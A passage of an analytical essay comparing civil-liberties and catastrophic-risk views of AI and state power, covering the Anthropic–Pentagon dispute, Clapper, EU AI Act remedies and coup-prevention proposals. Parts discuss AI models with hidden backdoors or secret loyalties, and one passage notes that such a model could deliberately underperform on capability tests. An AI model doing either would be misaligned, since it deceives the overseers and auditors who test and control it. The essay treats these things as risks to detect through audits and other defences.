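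Each camp's remedy could succeed without preventing what the other camp fears. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT called autonomous weapons an important public issue but addressed only surveillance. A country could adopt every privacy law they want and still give a single obedient AI model control of its army. It could also divide command of its drones among a dozen officers, as Forethought would prefer, and still use those drones to film everyone who goes to a protest.

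## Whether a company may refuse the state

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Digital-rights groups have fought such surveillance for years, and autonomous weapons could give a ruler the obedient army in Forethought's scenarios. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors.

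### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military came to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

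In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered Claude not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

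On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that the company was essential to it.

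Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

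### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures that month, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined in April to suspend the designation under the other law.

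The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describe the second ruling. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
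| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, by 2–1 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
| No hearing before the decision | Violated due process | Lawful, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |

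The different definitions come from the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The courts do conflict over motive. Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes it hard to believe that the company's public statements played no part. But Hegseth's ultimatum depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term, not on whether it kept quiet.

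Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was defending its own speech and business, and the people whose data the Pentagon buys were not parties to either case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The designation under the broader law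 stands until the court acts.

The dispute has at least three readings. Anthropic may have been a check on the state, it may have been an unelected power that should not decide such things, or the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use may have been a step towards concentrated power. These readings are compatible, and some people hold more than one.

### The company as a check on the state

EFF backed the refusal before the deadline passed. It said that technology companies often break their human rights promises for reasons such as profit, and that government pressure should not be another. EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute later joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which supported Anthropic.

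This reading assumes that some lawful uses of AI are abuses, that Congress has failed to prohibit them, and that a supplier's refusal can make them harder. The first two assumptions are easy to defend because agencies still buy data without a warrant.

The manpower argument also gives catastrophic-risk thinkers a reason to favor this reading. Once Claude does the analysts' work, the people who build and sell the model are among the few left who can refuse the state. But one company is much easier to threaten or replace than thousands of analysts acting separately.

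Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the word "veto" suggests. Lin found in the order that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had accepted the limits and secretly ignored them.

### The company as an unelected power

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government at the D.C. Circuit. One of its lawyers, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer assumes that those who decide how to fight a war should answer to the public, and that a supplier of critical technology has power over the military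 even if it means no harm.

The best evidence for this view is Michael's testimony about a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the policy, which is fair, but a commander under attack would still have had to wait for an executive's answer.

EFF also objects to executives making these decisions. It was glad that a chief executive had done the right thing but called this "not a sustainable or reliable solution to build our rights on". It wants Congress and the courts to impose the limits. Amodei similarly told an interviewer that limiting domestic mass surveillance is "Congress's job".

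EFF can consistently hold both positions because refusing to take part in something is different from deciding whether it may happen. A printer who turns down a pamphlet has not banned it. EFF thinks Anthropic was right to turn down the work, but doesn't want Americans' privacy to depend on the company refusing again. Anthropic's founders, who keep most of the votes outside the trust's share of the board, could change their minds, and no voter or ordinary shareholder could stop them.

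Gorski and Toomey, the ACLU lawyers, likewise argue that rights shouldn't depend on "the whims of one CEO". They want Congress to close the data broker loophole and restrict how the government uses new AI tools, including any use that threatens free speech and association. In *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, Strover (2026) sees "no real hero" in the dispute, since the military already used Claude widely and Anthropic had integrated it with products from Palantir. She wants the public to set the terms through democratic institutions.

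EFF, the ACLU lawyers and Thayer all reject private control over state policy, but they disagree about who should decide. Thayer would leave the decision to officials who answer to the president and the public, while EFF and the ACLU don't trust the executive branch to interpret the limits on its own surveillance. Axios quotes Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, who thinks a democracy is in a bad position if either the Pentagon or a company writes these rules.

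### Influence over the model as a security risk

The government's case in court went beyond the contract. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. This resembles Forethought's fear of secret loyalties, but here the state used the argument against a developer that had openly disagreed with it.

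Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority is right that control over training gives a supplier lasting influence. Although cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, Forethought expects a military could miss a well-hidden loyalty. But this applies to every developer. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

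A public refusal is poor evidence of a hidden loyalty, because a chief executive who planned to betray the military would have good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. Replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable supplier therefore does little about secret loyalties. Independent audits would address them directly. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, would also help, because no single developer could then disable all of the military's AI systems.

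A more ordinary risk is that a supplier that dislikes how the military uses its model may decline to provide the next one, and replacing it takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. This is a good reason to have a second supplier ready, but it hardly requires treating the first one as a potential saboteur.

### Unrestricted use as a step towards concentration

The remaining reading focuses on the state's demand for "all lawful uses." If the law is silent on a new use of AI, and the executive branch decides for itself what is lawful, that phrase means almost whatever the executive wants. A supplier that accepts the term gives up its right to object to uses nobody has thought of yet. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the same permission, so the demand was not specific to Anthropic.

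The penalty can also influence companies outside the dispute. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented at the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or be branded a security threat. She argued that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

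Developers could refuse to build military AI that puts the president above the law. Someone who worries about coups would recognize the danger in a government that can threaten a company's whole business, because that threat could pressure the developers into agreeing.

Armies don't normally ask manufacturers for permission to use what they buy. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told Axios it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law. I think this answers the claim that the demand was sinister in itself, but it doesn't justify the penalty. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else without forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

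The episode is still far from entrenchment. A judge suspended most of the measures within a month, Congress can rewrite both laws, and Anthropic, which had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, still completed its share offering in November. By Stead and Hobbs's definition, the episode was at most an early attempt to remove one check on the executive.

### How clear the red lines were

In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026), the editor of the legal site Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit and calls the government's action "a gross abuse". But he thinks the company failed to explain what it was refusing.

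American law has no category called "mass surveillance," and the term covers both legal and illegal practices. It is legal to film everyone who approaches the Pentagon and compare their faces with those of known terrorists, but illegal to target Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. Since the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic must have meant to exclude some lawful surveillance, but its public statements didn't specify which.

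Wittes would define the forbidden activity as covertly collecting bulk data on Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or other legal process. This definition would cover satellite images and financial records as well as communications, whether or not the collection was legal. But it would let Claude analyse data the government already had. That makes the rule clearer but much weaker, because the ACLU's main worry is that agencies will buy records in bulk and then have AI turn them into profiles.

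The limit on weapons has a different weakness. Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. Wittes points out that the US military does not currently use weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement, so this half of the dispute may not have concerned any real case.

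For catastrophic-risk thinkers, the bigger problem is that an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the technology improves enough. Amodei also wants guardrails that don't yet exist, and that demand might outlast the reliability objection. But a coup with robot soldiers becomes possible only once the robots work well, and by then Anthropic's main stated reason for refusing would be gone.

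### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to early reports, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the earlier rate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the original deal was "opportunistic and sloppy". The company then published additional terms that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and deliberate tracking of them, including with commercially acquired personal data. The terms also prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI said the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its tools.

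EFF calls the wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon "weasel words". One problem is that the government describes much of its surveillance as incidental. Another is that a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring seems to allow monitoring under some constraint, and the contract doesn't say who decides how much constraint is enough. The contract also ties its limits to "applicable laws", which the government has interpreted loosely. OpenAI replied that it expects the way it deploys its models to help it verify that the Pentagon respects the limits. EFF answers that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

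The additions still improved the deal somewhat. Two days after the original announcement, Axios had reported that the deal did not explicitly rule out using purchased data, and the amended text at least mentions such data. On paper, it also restricts more than Wittes's proposal, which would not limit analysis. This suggests that customers and employees can push a company towards better terms. But neither they nor the people who might be under surveillance can check whether the Pentagon keeps to those terms.

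### When a rival will say yes

Anthropic's refusal changed the Pentagon's suppliers more than its capabilities. Hegseth had predicted this at the February meeting, and by May the Pentagon had deals with eight other companies for its classified networks.

A private veto gets weaker with every additional supplier. If nine companies can do the job and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all nine refuse is about 13%. The real chance is probably lower, since each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies and a penalty like Anthropic's discourages refusal.

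A company would have a stronger veto if its model were far better than anyone else's. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Being ahead technically evidently gave the government a reason to keep dealing with Anthropic, though this doesn't show that the government accepted either red line.

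A company's refusal is mostly a protest while rivals are close behind. If the company pulls far enough ahead for its refusal to constrain the state, it has the kind of lead that catastrophic-risk thinkers fear, and it could use the same leverage to protect itself from regulation.

The Pentagon would find it harder to get around refusals by several companies at once. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and Strover reports that OpenAI's lead robotics researcher resigned over the Pentagon contract. But even if every leading developer refused, the Pentagon could download a somewhat weaker model and run it without anyone's permission. A law against the surveillance itself would apply no matter which model the Pentagon used.

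## Redress after harm and prevention of irreversible harm

A law against surveillance protects people only if someone can enforce it. Digital-rights groups rely heavily on redress, meaning legal remedies for people already harmed, such as complaints, appeals, compensation or orders to stop. Catastrophic-risk thinkers focus mostly on prevention because they fear a harm that no remedy could undo.

### What redress requires

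Redress requires an identifiable victim who knows about the harm and has standing, which is the right to bring a particular complaint to a particular court. The court must be able to order a remedy, and the defendant must obey.

Glukhin, the Moscow protester, met every condition but the last, because Russia had stopped communicating with the court by the time he won. People whose location data an agency has bought usually meet far fewer of them, because nobody tells them about the purchase.

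### Secret surveillance in *Clapper*

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' calls and emails from American communications companies. Congress added it in 2008. Under the older rules, the government had to show a special intelligence court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court approves general procedures for up to a year and doesn't review each target. Agencies may not deliberately target Americans, but they can pick up an American's conversation with a targeted foreigner.

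A group of lawyers, journalists and human-rights organisations sued on the day the law was enacted. Their work involved talking to people the government was likely to watch. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had a client who had been acquitted of terrorism charges. Under the older rules, the government had intercepted some 10,000 of the client's phone calls and 20,000 emails.

The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) that none of them had standing. Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", so a reasonable likelihood of interception was not enough. According to the majority, the plaintiffs' fear depended on five guesses:

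1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 to do so, and not some other power.
3. The intelligence court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those it caught.

The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. The majority also relied on *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Court rejected a suit by people who said Army surveillance had discouraged them from exercising their right to free speech. In American law, a chilling effect is not enough by itself to give someone standing to sue.

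The majority faulted the plaintiffs for having "no actual knowledge" of whom the government targeted, although the government keeps this secret. The plaintiffs argued that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The majority answered that this wouldn't be a reason to let them sue, and that courts could review the surveillance in other ways. The intelligence court reviews the procedures, a company ordered to assist with surveillance can challenge the order, and the government must notify people before it uses intercepted material against them in court. None of these helps someone whose messages an agency reads but never uses in a case.

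Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. The government had the motive and the ability, and it had done the same thing before. The intelligence court was unlikely to stop it. In 2011 the court approved 1,674 of 1,676 applications, and the government withdrew the other two. Breyer seems to have judged the facts better than the majority did. But the majority worried mainly about the separation of powers, because if a reasonable fear of interception were enough to sue, judges would end up supervising intelligence work that they usually leave to Congress and the president.

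Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The intelligence court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection go on until that expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The government wants Congress to restore the law, while advocacy groups want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats are pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes over.

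### The EU AI Act's complaint and explanation rights

Article 85 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Complainants need grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, but they do not have to be victims, so they avoid the standing problem that defeated the *Clapper* plaintiffs.

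The authority must take a complaint "into account" in its monitoring and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or to compensation. Lawmakers apparently expected other laws to provide these, since the Act's Recital 170 states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies".

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a high-risk AI system, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The system must be listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and policing, but systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the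 system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can make exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

One such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, describes a case about it in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). An algorithm rated a woman in Austria as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company cited trade secrets when she asked why. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the algorithm had actually reached its result. BEUC wants Article 86 to have the same force. It also wants people to be able to use an explanation to identify a possible breach and then report it under Article 85. BEUC argues that the right to complain isn't effective without useful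 information.

Campaigners asked for a section of the Act called "Rights of Affected Persons" but got a short chapter on remedies. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and others, concludes that the right to complain "lacks teeth". It argues that victims have no right to representation and that public-interest groups cannot complain. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Article 85, which allows complaints from legal persons, including organisations. But a group that complains in its own name still can't claim anything for the victim.

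Secrecy is a bigger gap. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for national security. People are therefore least likely to find out about an AI system when the state uses it to detain or deport them. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* would have had no standing problem under Article 85, but they couldn't have used it against an intelligence programme.

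The rights also depend on rules that are not yet in force. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify a system as high-risk also start in December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect until then. Systems already in use in December 2027 must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

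The same amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did strengthen enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act on an Article 85 complaint about the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, order changes and impose fines. The fines go into the EU budget, so even a successful complaint may end the practice without compensating the victim.

### Why entrenchment defeats redress

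Congress could give people like the *Clapper* plaintiffs a right to sue, and the EU could make its police register public. After entrenchment, no one would be able to make such corrections.

A ruler might control the courts directly. In Forethought's story of a president who replaces officials with AI, the judges allow it under pressure. Even if the judges stayed independent, they would need clerks, police and ministries to carry out their orders. If AI systems loyal to the ruler did that work, a court's decisions against the ruler could have no effect.

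Redress might also be impossible because the ruler never loses power. Victims of past dictatorships have sometimes won compensation or seen officials stand trial after the regime fell. The entrenched regime that Stead and Hobbs describe would not fall, so even victims with perfect records of what happened to them would never find a court to hear their case.

The *Clapper* test makes the timing worse, because a judge would probably call the threat speculative before a seizure of power, and afterwards there might be no independent judge. Courts do sometimes act on a risk. The *Clapper* majority distinguished an earlier case in which alfalfa farmers could sue over a genetically engineered variety, because other farmers were already planting it within range of the bees that pollinated the plaintiffs' crops. Similar evidence of a coming coup, such as a training log that shows someone building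 a secret loyalty into a model, might persuade a judge. But plotters would hide such evidence, so someone would have to look for it.

### How prevention would work

Forethought's report on coups calls for alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, to find secret loyalties. Since a secretly loyal model would behave well under observation, auditors need access to its internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also get the training code, the code that generated the data and the full history of changes. Planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques, which could be much easier to spot in the code than in the finished model.

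Forethought prefers independent auditors, but if a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought would accept a deep audit by an internal team and a shallower one by outsiders. This is a weak compromise when the main suspect is the chief executive, who can dismiss the internal team. Audits also have to start early, on models that the company uses only internally. By the time an army buys a system, an earlier model with a secret loyalty may have done extensive work to help that system pass the army's tests.

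Other measures make it harder for one person to secretly build a loyalty into a model. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review every piece of code. Using a model without its safeguards would require permission from more than one person. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

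Security also has to hold against senior executives, who can demand access. One protection is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters as soon as training ends. Changing the parameters changes the code, so people who keep copies of the code in several safe places can check for tampering. The fingerprint can't detect a loyalty that was already there when training ended. Researchers also often retrain models for legitimate reasons, and retraining can remove safeguards. Forethought admits that this problem needs more work. It wants a team of testers to try both to obtain an unguarded model and to plant a loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible.

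A legislature could also attach duties to capability thresholds, so that a duty begins when a model can do some specified thing, whether or not it has harmed anyone. For example, Forethought wants substantial government oversight of weapons research once AI makes that research powerful enough. It also wants developers to use a model with strong hacking abilities to repair the defences of critical systems before they release it widely. A test result is enough to trigger such a duty, so nobody has to find a victim or establish standing.

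However, the test result has to be reliable. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on the test, and a company could keep its best model to itself. Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose their internal models' capabilities to auditors, government officials, legislators from all the major parties and a significant number of employees.

These safeguards slow development and can create legal risks, which gives an ambitious leader a respectable reason to remove them. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them. But no government can rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Forethought also expects that many potential plotters would act if an easy chance came along but wouldn't spend years creating one.

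### An example with invented numbers

One way to compare the two threats is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its yearly damage and the number of years until someone corrects it. All the figures here are invented, and one unit of harm is the damage an ordinary programme of abuse does in a year.

| Scenario | Probability | Harm per year | Years until correction | Expected loss |
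|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that a court eventually stops | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Seizure of power that becomes entrenched | 0.01 | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Seizure of power that people reverse | 0.01 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The entrenched regime is one-fiftieth as likely as the abuse, but its expected loss is 80 times as large. If people can overthrow the regime after ten years, its expected loss falls slightly below that of the abuse. The two losses are equal if overthrowing it takes twelve and a half years.

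Even someone who doubts that any regime could last a thousand years may have to take the possibility seriously. Suppose a seizure of power would usually last ten years but had a small chance of lasting a thousand. Its expected loss would equal that of the abuse if this chance were only about 1 in 400.

The best reason to distrust the calculation is that its ranking depends on the chance of permanence, and nobody can tell whether that is 1 in 40 or 1 in 40,000. Abuses also add up. Eighty separate programmes like the one in the table would cause as much loss as the entrenched regime, and no one doubts that such programmes exist. The size of a threat also does not determine where effort does the most good. A privacy law that halved the loss from abuse would save 1.25. An audit rule that cut the risk of a seizure by one hundredth would save 2 if the regime were permanent, but only 0.02 if people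 could reverse it in ten years.

### The dispute over precaution

A civil-liberties lawyer could object that prevention rests on speculation. Forethought's scenarios involve many steps, like the harms the plaintiffs feared in *Clapper*, and a state should need more than a hypothetical scenario to justify restricting people's freedom.

A long chain of events makes an outcome less likely, but not impossible. If a coup needed five steps, each with a 40% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 1%, the figure in the table. Breyer argues similarly in his dissent that although "[t]he future is inherently uncertain", courts often act to prevent harms that are only likely. He could point to past interceptions and the intelligence court's record of approvals, but nobody has such a record for AI-enabled coups, so any figure for each step is a guess. That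 favours preventive measures that are cheap, or that would be useful even if no coup was coming.

The lawyer might also say that preventive powers invite abuse. Congress passed Section 702 partly to help agencies stop terrorist attacks, and 18 years later they are still collecting intelligence under it even though the law has lapsed. The supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also exists to prevent harm, but Judge Lin found the government had used it largely to punish criticism. A regulator that can inspect or halt AI models could threaten a developer in the same way.

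How serious this objection is depends on what kind of abuse follows. Suppose a new agency halves the chance that a company will seize power permanently, which reduces expected harm by 100 in the example, but raises the chance of ordinary abuse from 0.5 to 0.6. The extra abuse adds only 0.5 to expected harm. But if the agency also raises the chance of permanent government entrenchment by half a percentage point, the entire benefit disappears. So the most dangerous preventive powers are those that concentrate control over AI. A duty to let several independent auditors examine a model gives the state much less power than a single national AI project would, and Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary. The human-rights test also applies to preventive powers, which provides a further safeguard.

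Catastrophic-risk thinkers object in turn that redress comes too late, which is true if a regime is permanent. Digital-rights groups can reply that they also try to prevent harm. Access Now and others want a ban on biometric identification in public places, which would apply before any particular person had suffered. Redress also helps prevent harm, because officials who expect to lose in court may hesitate. This deterrent works on a police chief who will still be answerable to the courts, but it's unlikely to work on someone who expects to control them.

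### Whether enforcing rights now protects courts later

Redress after harm may also help prevent irreversible harm, which should make it attractive to people concerned with catastrophic risk. Every time a court orders an agency to stop and the agency complies, judges, lawyers and officials practise skills and habits they would need in a crisis. Lawyers learn how to get evidence from a reluctant government, and officials get used to obeying a judge over their own superiors. A president who then tried to ignore a major ruling would have to overcome a habit of complying with courts that thousands of people share.

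In the example, routine enforcement could shorten the time until correction. Suppose it gave people a 10% chance of reversing, within ten years, a seizure of power that would otherwise be permanent. The expected loss would fall from 200 to about 180. That reduction of 20 is eight times the entire loss from the ordinary abuse, so the lawsuits might do more good by their effect on institutions than by what they win for the plaintiffs.

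The 10% is a guess, like the other figures, and the evidence is mixed. In the Anthropic case, a court with long experience of reviewing government decisions suspended most of the measures within a month. But Russia left the European human-rights system after belonging to it for more than two decades. Agencies can also learn from regular litigation that secrecy works, if courts repeatedly turn people away, as in *Clapper*.

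Officials are in the habit of obeying judges. If a government replaces them with AI systems, that habit is lost unless developers train the systems to follow court orders even when the head of state objects. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, but admits that it is unclear what they should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

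## What each camp sought and won in the EU AI Act

Both camps lobbied the same EU AI Act negotiators in the same months of 2023. Digital-rights groups wanted to stop police and border agencies from using certain kinds of AI, while catastrophic-risk groups wanted duties for the companies that build the most capable models. If the two agendas conflict, the conflict should be visible in these negotiations.

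### How the Act was made

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. They reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

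The Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal, but the companies and agencies involved must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Some other systems, including chatbots, only have to meet transparency requirements, and the Act adds no new rules for the rest.

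This scheme doesn't suit a model like GPT-4, which can write a poem, a computer program or a reference for a job applicant. The Council and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025) explains that these rules depend on what a model can do rather than on how people use it.

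### What rights groups asked for and got

In September 2023, Access Now and other organisations signed a joint statement on police technology, with an annex listing the articles they wanted lawmakers to change. Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter with dozens of other organisations, added demands about impact assessments and about who decides whether a system is high-risk. On 29 November, a week before the final talks, 16 organisations repeated the main points to the Council in EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023). After the deal, AlgorithmWatch and its partners compared the text with their demands.

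| Demand | Article | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric identification in public places, live or on stored footage, for everyone | 5 and 26 | Bans only live use by police, with exceptions. Searching stored footage is high-risk but legal |
| Ban all predictive policing, whether about people or places | 5 | Bans predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
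| Ban emotion recognition | 5 | Bans it at work and in education. Police and border agencies may use it |
| No blanket exemption for national security | 2 | Excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| Impact assessments for all high-risk AI | 27 | Covers public bodies and some private users |
| Treat every system on the high-risk list as high-risk | 6 | Lets providers decide that a listed system is not high-risk, if they register their reasons |
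| Put police and border systems in the public register | 49 | Puts them in a section closed to the public |
| Ban exports of prohibited systems | 2 | No such ban |

The groups won a ban on police use of live facial recognition, with three exceptions. Police may scan a crowd to find victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and the country must first pass a law allowing such use. AlgorithmWatch and its partners regard the exceptions as a defeat because they could make some live uses legal in the EU for the first time.

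The limits on searching stored footage are looser. In *The Member States' Wish List*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Henning understood the deal to allow such searches only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. According to AlgorithmWatch, suspicion of any crime may be enough under the March 2024 text. Either version would probably have protected someone like Glukhin, whose offence was administrative, not criminal.

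Rights groups persuaded lawmakers to require fundamental rights impact assessments. Before a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who is eligible for a benefit, Article 27 requires the office to describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and what the office will do if that happens. AlgorithmWatch and its partners object that the office doesn't have to decide whether the risks are acceptable under human-rights law, or prevent them where it can. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to involve the people affected. The office has to publish a summary of its assessment, but police and migration authorities do not.

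The national-security exemption could undo much of the rest of the Act. The rule-of-law letter accepted that national security can sometimes justify an exception, but asked for exceptions to be assessed case by case. It cited Pegasus, spyware used in some EU countries against journalists and opposition politicians. Under the final Act, a government could set up biometric mass surveillance on national-security grounds without an impact assessment or any of the Act's other safeguards, although other EU laws and the human-rights test might still apply.

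The exemption is even wider than the one the Council proposed during the final talks, in a text that Henning published. That text expressly excluded only military and defence systems, and otherwise said that the Act would not affect governments' powers over national security. The final Act also expressly excludes national-security systems.

### Duties for general-purpose models

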